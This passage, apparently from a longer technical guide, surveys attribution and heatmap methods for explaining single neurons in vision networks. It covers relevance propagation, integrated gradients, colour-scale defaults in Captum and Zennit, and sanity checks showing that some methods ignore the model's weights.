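LayerCAM avoids both problems by multiplying gradient and activation at each position before summing over the channels. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) gives its formula as ReLU(Σ_k ∂f/∂A^k ⊙ A^k), where ⊙ is position-by-position multiplication. This is gradient times input, with the activations of an earlier layer as the input. LayerCAM seems the safer choice for a neuron.

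### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the neuron's activation as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the units of each preceding layer until it reaches the pixels. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, give the basic rule as

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j, with z_j = Σ_i z_ij.

Here z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j in the forward pass, which equals unit i's activation times the weight between them. Unit i's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all units above it, R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}. If unit j has a relevance of 4, and its two inputs contributed 1.5 and 0.5, they receive 3 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the heatmap breaks the activation down into contributions.

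The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, z_j is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 50 and −49. Adding a small number ε to the size of the denominator limits this but loses some relevance. Another variant, the γ rule, increases the positive weights so that they dominate.

Without such changes, relevance propagation adds little in ReLU networks. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), it reduces to gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the equivalence for the ε rule in networks without biases. In networks with biases, the equivalence depends on whether the biases count as inputs. If z_j includes the bias of the "both" neuron, the regions receive 1 each and the bias receives −1, as with gradient times input.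 If z_j leaves out the bias, the regions receive 0.5 each.

Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a baseline. When s1 and s2 both rise from 0 to 1, the input of the "either" neuron's ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 0.5, instead of the gradient, which would be 0, and gives each region 0.5. It needs only one backward pass after the two forward passes, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that neither DeepLIFT nor relevance propagation is implementation invariant.

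The table lists the scores of the two regions at s1 = s2 = 1. Where the "either" neuron has two entries, the first is for the version with one ReLU and the second for the version with two.

| Method | "Both" neuron | "Either" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline strengths 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
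| Integrated gradients, baseline strengths 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0; 1 and 1 |
| Relevance propagation, bias left out | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0; 0.5 and 0.5 |

Attribution methods also often disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a study should report the baseline, path or propagation rule along with the heatmap. The toy neurons support this advice, since the scores in the table differ even though all of them are calculated correctly.

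Researchers are still revising the propagation rules. Zimmermann and Loho rewrite a ReLU network as the difference of two networks without negative weights, which preserves information about units whose output is zero. Their method, SplitLRP, applies relevance propagation to this pair. On VGG16, its heatmaps were the most stable under small changes to the image, with a sensitivity score of 0.28, compared with 0.49 for the better of two γ-rule settings. But on a test of whether the highlighted pixels matter, it scored 0.15, below both the γ rule (0.28) and random heatmaps (0.20). These results are for class scores, so they may not carry over to hidden neurons.

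### Relevance for a class through one neuron

Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues published in 2023, connects a neuron's heatmap with a class score. It starts at the class and lets relevance pass only through chosen neurons:

R_{i←j} = δ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j.

δ_j is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for all others in their layer. In every other layer, it is 1 for all neurons. If the snow neuron contributes 6 points to a "ski resort" score of 10, the conditional heatmap distributes those 6 points over the pixels.

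The conditional heatmap can differ from one that starts at the neuron. Suppose the snow neuron is equally active on a ski slope and on a white roof, but the class score depends only on its activation on the slope. A heatmap for the neuron's mean activation marks both places, while the conditional heatmap marks only the slope. The backward pass should start at the neuron if the goal is to find out what the neuron responds to in an activation interval. The conditional heatmap shows which part of that response contributed to a particular classification.

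### What transformers require

The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients work unmodified in a vision transformer, because every step is differentiable. Grad-CAM needs the patch tokens arranged back into a grid, without the CLS token. The rules of deconvolution and guided backpropagation have no exact counterpart for GELU, because it doesn't switch cleanly between on and off.

Relevance propagation needs new rules for attention because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image: a weight, which determines how much one patch takes from another, and the value it takes. If the weight is 2 and the value is 3, the product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. One solution is to assign half of the product to each factor. Another is to treat the weight as a constant, so that the value receives all 6. With the second solution, the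 heatmap shows which content reached the neuron but not which pixels caused the attention to select it.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size, causes a different problem. Doubling every value in a token before this step doesn't change the result, so gradient times input for the token just before normalisation sums to zero, whatever the neuron's activation. A propagation rule can avoid this by treating the scaling factor as a constant.

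These choices affect the heatmap as much as the choice of baseline does, so a study of transformer neurons needs to state them. Evidence from convolutional networks is of limited use for transformers. SplitLRP, for example, depends on an identity for ReLU. Zimmermann and Loho suggest replacing other activation functions with small ReLU networks, but the only pretrained models in their experiments were VGG16 and ResNet18, which have no attention. For transformer neurons, integrated gradients has the advantage of needing no special rules, and the researcher can check the sum of its attributions directly.

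### What an unexpected image shares with a typical one

All these methods explain one image at a time. If a neuron that usually responds to bodies also responds to a teapot, a heatmap may mark the spout without explaining what a spout has to do with bodies. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, compare the unexpected image with a typical one. They studied neurons in the brains of two macaques and modelled each as a weighted sum of features from a ResNet-50, Σ w_i a_i, so the method applies equally to an artificial neuron with weights w_i. It works as follows:

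1. Multiply the features of each image by the neuron's weights, and pick the typical image whose products are most similar to those of the unexpected image, measured by cosine similarity.
2. Give each feature i a weight β_i = (w_i a_i)(w_i a′_i) / (‖w ⊙ a‖ ‖w ⊙ a′‖), where a and a′ are the features of the two images.
3. Compute the gradient heatmap of each feature on each image, smooth it, and scale it to length 1.
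4. Add up the heatmaps of all features, weighted by β_i, separately for the two images.

Suppose a neuron has weights 2, 2 and −1, and its inputs are 3, 0 and 1 on the unexpected image and 2, 4 and 1 on the typical one. The values of β are then 0.44, 0 and 0.02. The second feature contributes most to the neuron's activation on the typical image, but its β is 0 because it is absent from the unexpected one. The β values sum to the similarity, 0.46, and the total strength of each heatmap can't exceed this sum. Two images with little in common therefore get faint heatmaps, provided the viewer doesn't rescale the colours.

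A flaw in the formula is that it squares the weight, so the third feature in the example gets a positive β even though it inhibits the neuron on both images. Keeping only features with positive weights would restrict the heatmap to what excites the neuron.

Lappe and colleagues fitted their models to recordings for 475 images of a computer-generated macaque and then used them to predict responses to objects. The predictions had a significant positive correlation with the real responses at about 94 percent of recording sites in one region and 95 percent in the other. In examples selected from sites where this correlation was above 0.4, the heatmaps linked long, thin object parts to arms and shoulders, and compact objects to crouching bodies. Some objects that strongly activated a neuron shared no visible feature with any of its top body images, so part of the response remained unexplained.

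For interval samples, the typical image could come from the top interval and the unexpected one from a lower interval. In ResNet-50's channel 136, this might show whether the dog-like images activate the channel through snow, as the skiing images do, or through something else.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

PURE also uses the units in the layer below, but to sort images into groups, on the idea that a polysemantic neuron receives its activation by different routes. Suppose a neuron responds to hairy dogs and mazes, and four units feed into it. A dog image might contribute 3, 2, 0 and 0, and a maze image 0, 0, 2 and 3. The activation is 5 in both cases, but it comes from different units.

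Dreyer and colleagues take the 100 images with the highest activation for neuron k and compute, for every unit i in the layer below,

R_i = A_i ∂A_k/∂A_i,

which is gradient times input stopped one layer down. They then sort the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters with k-means and treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron with the nearest cluster centre. In a ResNet-50, this separated lipsticks from boars for one neuron.

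To test PURE, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that matters for the neuron. They measured how similar the crops were using CLIP, which they acknowledge is only a stand-in for human judgement. Ideally, crops are similar within a cluster and different between clusters. By this measure, PURE separated the images better than clustering the activations of the neuron's whole layer, and almost as well as clustering the crops themselves with DINOv2. Whole-layer activations also reflect things in the image that the neuron ignores. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, these activations varied with the aeroplanes and boats in the picture.

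One weakness of PURE is that k-means returns two clusters even for a neuron with a single theme. Images can also activate a neuron through different routes and still share a theme. If one unit detects the left eye and another the right, a neuron that responds to either eye receives contributions of 0.9 and 0 for an image with only the left eye visible, and 0 and 0.9 for one with only the right. PURE would split this neuron in two, although "an eye" describes it well. The clusters also come from top-activating images, so a theme that appears only at lower activation would be assigned to the nearest cluster. Clustering a sample from each activation interval separately would avoid this.

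## Comparing heatmaps between activation intervals

Heatmaps from two activation intervals can look different because the neuron responds to different content in each. But the attribution method and the colour scale can also create differences unrelated to content, or hide differences that are.

### One neuron at four strengths

The table shows how the scores of the two regions change as the activation of the "both" neuron, ReLU(s1 + s2 − 1), rises. The baseline for integrated gradients sets both strengths to 0.

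| s1, s2 | Pre-activation | Activation | Gradient | Covering one region | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.17 | 1, 0.5 |
| 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

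On the path from the baseline to s1 = 1, s2 = 0.5, the sum of the strengths reaches 1 two thirds of the way along. The gradient is 1 only on the last third, so the regions score 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 and 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17. At full activation they score 0.5 each. The first region has the same strength in both images, but its score is a third lower here than at full activation because its effect depends on the other region. A viewer who looked only at that region might wrongly conclude that its content had become weaker.

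Two images in the table have an activation of 0.5. Integrated gradients gives them different heatmaps, but occlusion gives them the same one because covering either region reduces the activation to 0 in both images. The gradient is 1 wherever this neuron is active, so it can't distinguish an activation of 0.5 from one of 1. In a real network, the gradient varies between images, but its size doesn't necessarily correspond to the activation.

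### Blank heatmaps at zero activation

At s1 = 0.5 and s2 = 0.3, the pre-activation is −0.2, so a heatmap for the activation is blank. For the pre-activation, integrated gradients gives scores of 0.5 for s1 and 0.3 for s2. The scores are positive even though the pre-activation is negative, because the pre-activation rose from −1 at the baseline to −0.2. This heatmap marks the regions that brought the neuron closer to activating.

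The pre-activation is the best target in every interval, not only the lowest. At full activation, each region scores 0.5 if the target is the activation and 1 if it is the pre-activation, so switching targets between intervals would itself change the heatmaps. However, a heatmap for the pre-activation also marks evidence that the ReLU blocks from reaching later layers.

If the summary function is the maximum over positions, the intervals above zero contain the same images before and after ReLU. This isn't true of the mean, because negative activations lower it before ReLU but count as zero afterward.

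One of the comparison sets that Dalal and colleagues tried contained images with an activation of exactly zero. Such a set can include images with strongly negative pre-activations, which may have content of their own. In tootouch's *7.1 Learned Features*, for example, images synthesised to maximise the pre-activation of neuron 484 in a layer of InceptionV1 show wheels, while those synthesised to minimise it show something with eyes.

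In transformer neurons with GELU, two different pre-activations can give the same negative output. GELU multiplies the pre-activation by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below it, so pre-activations of −0.25 and −1.5 both give an output of about −0.10. An output interval around −0.10 therefore mixes images with quite different pre-activations. Below a pre-activation of about −0.75, the output rises as the pre-activation falls, so a gradient heatmap for the output has the opposite signs from one for the pre-activation. Using the pre-activation to define the intervals and compute the heatmaps avoids both problems.

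### Colour scales

Suppose two images have activations of 0.2 and 8, and their scores have the same spatial pattern. If the researcher scales each heatmap to its own maximum, the two heatmaps are identical.

The plotting function of Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, scales each heatmap separately and has no setting for a scale shared between images. It gives full colour to the highest scores that together make up 2 percent of the total, and divides the others by the smallest of these. If the divisor is below 0.00001, the function prints a warning but still draws the heatmap. For example, an activation of 0.2 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives about 0.000004 per pixel, which would trigger the warning, while the same activation spread over 1,000 pixels would not. One way to get a shared scale is to join all the heatmaps into one array before plotting.

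Zennit, another attribution library, also stretches the colours from the lowest to the highest score by default, but its vmin and vmax settings can set fixed limits instead (*Visualizing Results*).

A shared scale can make weak scores hard to see. If full colour stands for 8, a score of 0.2 gets 2.5 percent of full colour, which is practically invisible. A square-root scale would raise this to 16 percent, but a colour twice as strong would no longer mean a score twice as high. It seems better to show every heatmap twice, on the shared scale for its strength and on its own scale for its pattern, with the limits printed next to it.

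Even on a shared scale, an image with a lower activation can have a brighter heatmap. Suppose the scores sum to the activation, as they do for integrated gradients if the baseline has an activation of 0. An activation of 8 spread over 4,000 pixels averages 0.002 per pixel, while an activation of 0.2 spread over 50 pixels averages 0.004. The researcher should therefore print the activation and the sum of the scores too.

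*ChannelExplorer* (2025) shows image-level activations as a grid of channels and images. It applies a threshold at the 10th percentile before choosing colours, to keep low activations from dominating. The threshold is reasonable when searching for channels that separate classes, but it could hide differences within the lowest interval.

### Negative scores

A negative score marks a region that lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron might have the activation ReLU(s1 − s2), where s1 comes from a region that excites it and s2 from a region that inhibits it. At s1 = 1 and s2 = 0.6, the activation is 0.4, and integrated gradients gives the regions scores of 1 and −0.6. An image with s1 = 0.4 and s2 = 0 has the same activation, but its scores are 0.4 and 0. A moderate activation can therefore come from a strong match in one region that another region partly suppresses.

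Whether a viewer notices this depends on the software's defaults:

- Captum plots absolute values, so the regions with 1 and −0.6 both appear to drive the neuron.
- TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes a display that shows only positive scores, so the inhibiting region disappears.
- Zennit uses blue for low scores, white for the middle and red for high ones, but the middle isn't zero unless the user asks for a symmetric scale. With scores from −0.6 to 1, white stands for 0.2, and irrelevant background with a score of 0 looks pale blue, as if it inhibited the neuron.

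How a program combines the scores of a pixel's three colour channels also affects the heatmap. If the scores are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, Captum adds them to get 0, while an example in Zennit's documentation adds their absolute values to get 0.6.

At zero activation, occlusion can show inhibition that the gradient does not show. For the same neuron at s1 = 0.6 and s2 = 0.8, the gradient and integrated gradients are 0 for both regions. Covering the second region raises the activation from 0 to 0.6, so its occlusion score is −0.6.

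A negative score differs from a negative value in an activation map. The live maps of Sietzen and colleagues use blue where the neuron's own value is negative, so blue sky means that the neuron is negative at the sky, not that the sky lowers its value at the dog.

The sign also has a different meaning in a class heatmap. The 2022 preprint *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* explains that red regions in such a heatmap support the class and blue regions contradict it, and that this meaning is lost if one heatmap covers all classes. A heatmap for the sum of several neurons has the same problem, since a region can excite one neuron and inhibit another.

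### What a moderate activation can mean

If there are no substantial negative scores, a moderate activation still has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Expected heatmap | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak match: the whole feature is present but blurred, rotated or otherwise unusual | The usual regions, with lower scores | Sharpen or rotate the object |
| Small object | The usual pattern in a small area | Crop the image and enlarge the object |
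| Partial match: part of the feature is missing or hidden | Some of the usual regions faint or absent | Add the missing part |
| Different feature | Regions with other content | Cover everything else and see whether the activation stays in the interval |

Sietzen and colleagues give examples of weak matches. Removing the texture from a rendered 3D model of a dog lowered the activation of dog-related neurons in InceptionV1. Rotating a race car strongly changed the activation of two neurons that respond to oriented patterns.

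Small objects matter most when the image-level activation is the mean, so a high maximum with a low mean suggests a small object. A small object can also lower the maximum if the neuron responds most strongly to objects of a certain size.

To examine partial matches, Sietzen and colleagues cut the picture of the dog into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A neuron that responds strongly to left-facing dog faces was still active on pieces with parts of the face or textured parts of the body. They picked this one neuron by hand, so the example shows that partial matches occur but not how often.

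For the toy neuron, a heatmap can distinguish a weak match from a partial one. When both regions have strength 0.75, integrated gradients gives them equal scores, so the heatmap, on its own colour scale, looks exactly like the one at full activation. When the strengths are 1 and 0.5, the second region is half as bright as the first.

The most interesting explanation for a difference between heatmaps is that the neuron responds to a different feature in each interval, but this is also the easiest explanation to accept too soon. The dog-like animals in the lower range of ResNet-50's channel 136 may be such a feature. Oikarinen and Weng looked at random images from the top of the activation range for the most interpretable neurons of two layers. Their labels fitted the top 0.1 percent well, but the top 1 and 5 percent began to include quite different concepts, only slightly related to the label.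 Labels for simple concepts such as colours held up better.

They found this unsurprising because the probe dataset has few images of each complex concept. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 images per class. Even if all 50 images of one class activated a neuron more than any other image did, the top 1 percent would still include 450 images from other classes. These may be the dataset's closest matches to that class. Before concluding that a neuron has a second feature, the researcher should check whether the dataset's images of the known feature all have activations above the interval.

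### The complete procedure

The pseudocode below uses example values. Everything above the first loop is a choice to report with the heatmaps.

```
probe    = 50,000 validation images, near-duplicates removed
layer    = last convolutional layer
neuron   = channel 136
target   = pre-activation
summary  = maximum over positions
limits   = -2, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8
n, seed  = 10, 0
method   = integrated gradients, 50 steps
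baseline = uniform grey image
scale    = 99th percentile of |h| over all samples

for each image x in probe:
    f(x) = summary of target for neuron in layer

for each interval from z1 to z2:
    members = images with z1 <= f(x) < z2
    sample  = up to n members, drawn at random with seed
    for each x in sample:
        h(x) = heatmap of f at x, using method and baseline
        check that sum of h(x) is close to f(x) - f(baseline)

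for each sampled image x:
    draw h(x) with colours from -scale to +scale, white at 0
    draw h(x) again, scaled to its own maximum |h(x)|
    print f(x), f(baseline), sum of h(x), number of members
```

Every heatmap uses the same baseline image, so that the sums of the scores differ between intervals by as much as the activations do. If each photograph's baseline were its own blurred copy, the scores for a photograph with an activation of 6 and a blurred copy with an activation of 4 would sum to 2, the same as for a photograph with an activation of 2 and a blurred copy with an activation of 0.

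Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods around five choices: how to define a feature's absence, what reference to compare with, which path to take, how to perturb the image and what quantity to conserve. Comparing heatmaps between activation intervals adds the choices that determine which images the viewer sees.

### Software for single neurons

Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page documents the gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods based on Shapley values for single neurons. Captum also offers deconvolution for single neurons, and its other modules can replace whole image regions and record the resulting change.

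The user can select one position of one channel, or supply a function that combines several values, such as their mean or maximum. The documentation mentions the sum of neurons "with activations in a particular range", which would suit an activation interval applied to positions. If the user selects a range of neurons directly, the heatmap is computed for their sum.

Captum also has an option to explain a layer's input instead of its output. If the layer is the ReLU, its input is the pre-activation, so using this option avoids blank heatmaps.

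Captum's neuron conductance measures how the image affects a class score through the neuron, so it doesn't show what the neuron responds to by itself. For integrated gradients, Captum's default baseline is zero, although *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* advises users to choose the baseline carefully. A zero baseline is a black image only if the pixel values start at zero. Many networks subtract the average colour from the image first, which makes the zero baseline a uniform image of that colour.

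The zennit-crp package adds concept relevance propagation to Zennit. The example on PyPI's *zennit crp* page, for version 0.6.0, computes a heatmap for one channel conditioned on a class score, so it has the same limitation as conductance. The package picks the example images with the highest activation or the highest relevance to the prediction. For an intermediate ResNet layer, the page reports a correlation of 0.111 between the two, so the images with the highest relevance may not be near the top of the activation range. Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation* documents a version for the Julia language.

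For work on transformers, Prisma provides pretrained sparse autoencoders, small vision transformers and tutorial notebooks. Neither Captum's page on neurons nor zennit-crp's page describes how to select images from an activation interval, so researchers using either tool have to write that step themselves.

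## Whether a heatmap depends on the neuron it is meant to explain

Comparing heatmaps between activation intervals is informative only if the heatmaps depend on the neuron. Some backward methods produce nearly the same heatmap for every neuron in a layer. If a researcher applies one of them to a neuron that responds to grass, the heatmaps for photographs of dogs on lawns will highlight the dogs in every interval, and a viewer will probably conclude that the neuron responds to dogs.

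The case against such methods is a short argument:

1. A heatmap that explains a neuron has to change when the neuron's weights change.
2. With some methods, the heatmap hardly changes even if random numbers replace the weights.
3. The heatmaps of these methods therefore don't explain the neuron.

This argument mostly doesn't apply to occlusion, which uses only the neuron's activations, so two neurons that respond differently to the covered copies get different heatmaps. A backward method also uses the weights and active units below the neuron. These are shared with the other neurons in the layer, and their effect can dominate the heatmap.

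### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps for class scores. They replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Randomising all of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, took 17 steps. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), and ran a version that randomises a single layer while the others keep their trained weights.

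They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one using the signed scores and one using their absolute values. The third was SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the two heatmaps.

The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, and from its product with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. On an X-ray from a bone-age dataset, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable heatmaps for a trained network and a completely random one. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

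With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird remained recognisable in the heatmaps after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the image, so its outlines remain whatever the weights are, but the weights determine which regions count for or against the output. Plotting absolute values therefore hides the part of these heatmaps that depends most on the network.

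The verdicts also depend on the measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, although Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures against pure noise, which scored close to 0. Noise is a lenient standard because correct heatmaps for two different neurons may have a lot in common if they explain the same photograph.

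In their second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed considerably. The guided backpropagation heatmaps also changed, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Neither test applies directly to hidden neurons. Channel 136 in one network has no counterpart in a network trained from scratch, so the label test works only for output neurons. In the weight test, randomising the layers above a hidden neuron has no effect, since the network computes the neuron's activation before those layers. The test has to start with the neuron's own weights and continue downward.

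One of their examples does apply to a hidden neuron. The network slides a single random 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results, so its output is the sum of a first-layer neuron's activation map. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the gradient there is the sum of the weights applied to that pixel at the positions where the neuron is active. In a uniform area, the neuron is active at all nine positions or at none, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at edges, where the neuron is active at only some of them. Even the plain gradient can therefore look like an edge detector for a first-layer neuron with random weights.

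### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image in a random convolutional network with enough filters. A small example shows how. Suppose a patch has two pixels with values 1 and 0, and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively to the patch, so ReLU switches off the others. If the signals arriving from above are 0.5 and −0.5, the gradient is

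0.5 · (1, 1) − 0.5 · (1, −1) = (0, 1),

which looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and gets (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to it. Every active filter matches the patch to some extent, and guided backpropagation adds up active filters with positive weights only. With many random filters, the parts that don't match the patch cancel out and the patch itself remains. The gradient has signals of both signs, so the matching parts cancel as well, leaving noise.

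Small filters make it practical to recover the image. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Random networks without local filters produced only noise on full-size images. Deconvolution also recovers the image, but only if the network has max pooling.

In a trained network the recovery is partial, because the convolutional layers filter out some of the patches. Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained weights up to its last group of convolutional layers and randomised the rest, and the guided backpropagation heatmap was almost the same as for the fully trained network. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer, the heatmap became blurry. So guided backpropagation depends partly on the weights, mostly those in layers that all the class scores share. Across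 10,000 images, its heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less than the gradient's did.

They extend this claim to single neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, arguing that guided backpropagation gives any two of these neurons almost the same heatmap. Part of their evidence is that the incoming weights of two randomly picked neurons have similar histograms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a histogram doesn't show which input each weight belongs to. Two neurons could have the same weights in a different order and respond to different things.

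### How relevance rules lose information about the neuron

Many versions of relevance propagation have a similar problem for another reason. The z⁺ rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs using positive contributions only:

R_{i←j} = (z⁺_ij / Σ_i z⁺_ij) R_j,

where z⁺_ij is the contribution z_ij if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Passing relevance down one layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same output.

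Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 percent to the second. The second unit passes 40 percent to the first unit below and 60 percent to the second. The table shows how a relevance of 1 spreads through the layers below when it starts at either unit.

| Layers passed | Start at unit 1 | Start at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
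| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two heatmaps to 30 percent of what it was, so after four layers they are practically identical. If the shares could be negative, say 1.2 and −0.2 for the first unit and −0.3 and 1.3 for the second, each layer would increase the difference by 50 percent.

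Sixt and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images. On VGG-16, the z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. Rules that limit the weight of negative contributions also converged at the most common settings. DeepLIFT was the only method with modified propagation rules that passed, because its positive and negative scores can affect each other as they move back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too, as their theory predicts.

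The table combines these results with the earlier ones. All are for class scores.

| Method | Heatmap after randomising the upper layers | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, but SSIM stays high | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outlines stay, signs change | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Adebayo and colleagues, Sixt and colleagues |
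| Deconvolution | Hardly changes | Sixt and colleagues |
| Relevance propagation, z⁺ rule | Hardly changes | Sixt and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | Changes | Sixt and colleagues |

For hidden neurons, the problem should grow with the number of layers between the neuron and the pixels. A neuron in the third layer has only a few matrices below it, so its z⁺ heatmap may still be specific. Convergence is also slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, since relevance can't leave the neuron's receptive field. The γ rule approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows, so large values of γ probably cause the same problem.

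### Eight neurons on one photograph

There is less direct evidence on single neurons. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) reports that Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) found that heatmaps from deconvolution and related methods depend mainly on which units were active in the forward pass and which positions max pooling selected, and that these heatmaps mark any recognisable foreground object.

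Gu and colleagues include the plain gradient in their criticism, but their finding and the gradient's good results can both be true. Two gradient heatmaps may differ at nearly every pixel, and so be dissimilar by any pixel-based measure, but still be brightest on the same object.

Gu and colleagues then compared eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 on one photograph, which the network classified as a toyshop. Each neuron receives input from the whole image, so differences between the heatmaps couldn't be due to different receptive fields. Relevance propagation with the z⁺ rule gave almost identical heatmaps for all eight.

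Their remedy, contrastive relevance propagation, works as follows:

1. Compute the neuron's heatmap R as usual.
2. Reverse the signs of the neuron's incoming weights and start again with the same total relevance. The resulting heatmap, R_dual, begins at the units that inhibit the neuron.
3. Subtract, and set negative differences to zero: max(0, R − R_dual).

The subtraction removes what the two heatmaps have in common. After it, the heatmaps of three neurons on the toyshop photograph were centred on the lion, the gorilla and the monkey, respectively. Two others marked the eyes of an elephant and a bird, one marked the panda, and the last two marked the tiger.

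To check these differences, Gu and colleagues covered the brightest point of each heatmap with a 9-by-9-pixel patch and measured the change in all eight neurons. The neuron whose heatmap supplied the location often had the largest drop in activation. Measuring all eight neurons tests specificity better than measuring only one, because a patch on a prominent object may lower the activation of many neurons at once.

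A method can evidently find pixels that matter and still be poor at telling one neuron from another. In a related experiment on VGG-16's class scores, covering the brightest point of the guided backpropagation heatmap in the same way lowered the score the most, by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.37 for the z⁺ rule, 0.39 for the contrastive version and 0.08 for random locations.

Contrastive heatmaps also have weaknesses. In the example with two units per layer, if unit 1 excites the neuron and unit 2 inhibits it, then after four layers R is (0.575, 0.425) and R_dual is (0.567, 0.433), so the contrastive heatmap is (0.008, 0). It correctly singles out the first region, but its total is less than 1 percent of the original relevance, so small numerical effects could matter. Once scaled to its own maximum, it looks as strong as any other heatmap. A region also disappears if it excites and inhibits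 the neuron equally through different units, although covering it might change the activation. Gu and colleagues report that many active neurons shared the same contrastive heatmap, which could mean that the neurons are redundant or that the method still misses differences between them.

### Does a correct heatmap have to change?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a heatmap has to change with the weights. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is a black image, the background pixels are the same in both, so only the digit can account for a change in activation. This is true for a trained neuron and for one with random weights, so a correct heatmap for either marks the digit.

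Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, frame this objection as confounding. The task determines both the trained network's weights and the images used in the test. On tasks with one central object per image, a trained and a random network may depend on the same region, in which case similar heatmaps are not evidence for or against the method.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name whichever one belonged to a fixed group of five classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each marked both pictures for a random network, but only the espresso for the fine-tuned one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods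 from bad ones. They still accept that a heatmap independent of the model is useless for explaining it.

Their evidence consists of example heatmaps from different networks, judged by eye. It doesn't show that guided backpropagation produces different heatmaps for two neurons of the same network. The results of Nie and colleagues suggest how its heatmaps could depend on the network but not on the neuron. If fine-tuning makes the convolutional layers filter out the baboon, guided backpropagation will mark the espresso for every neuron above them.

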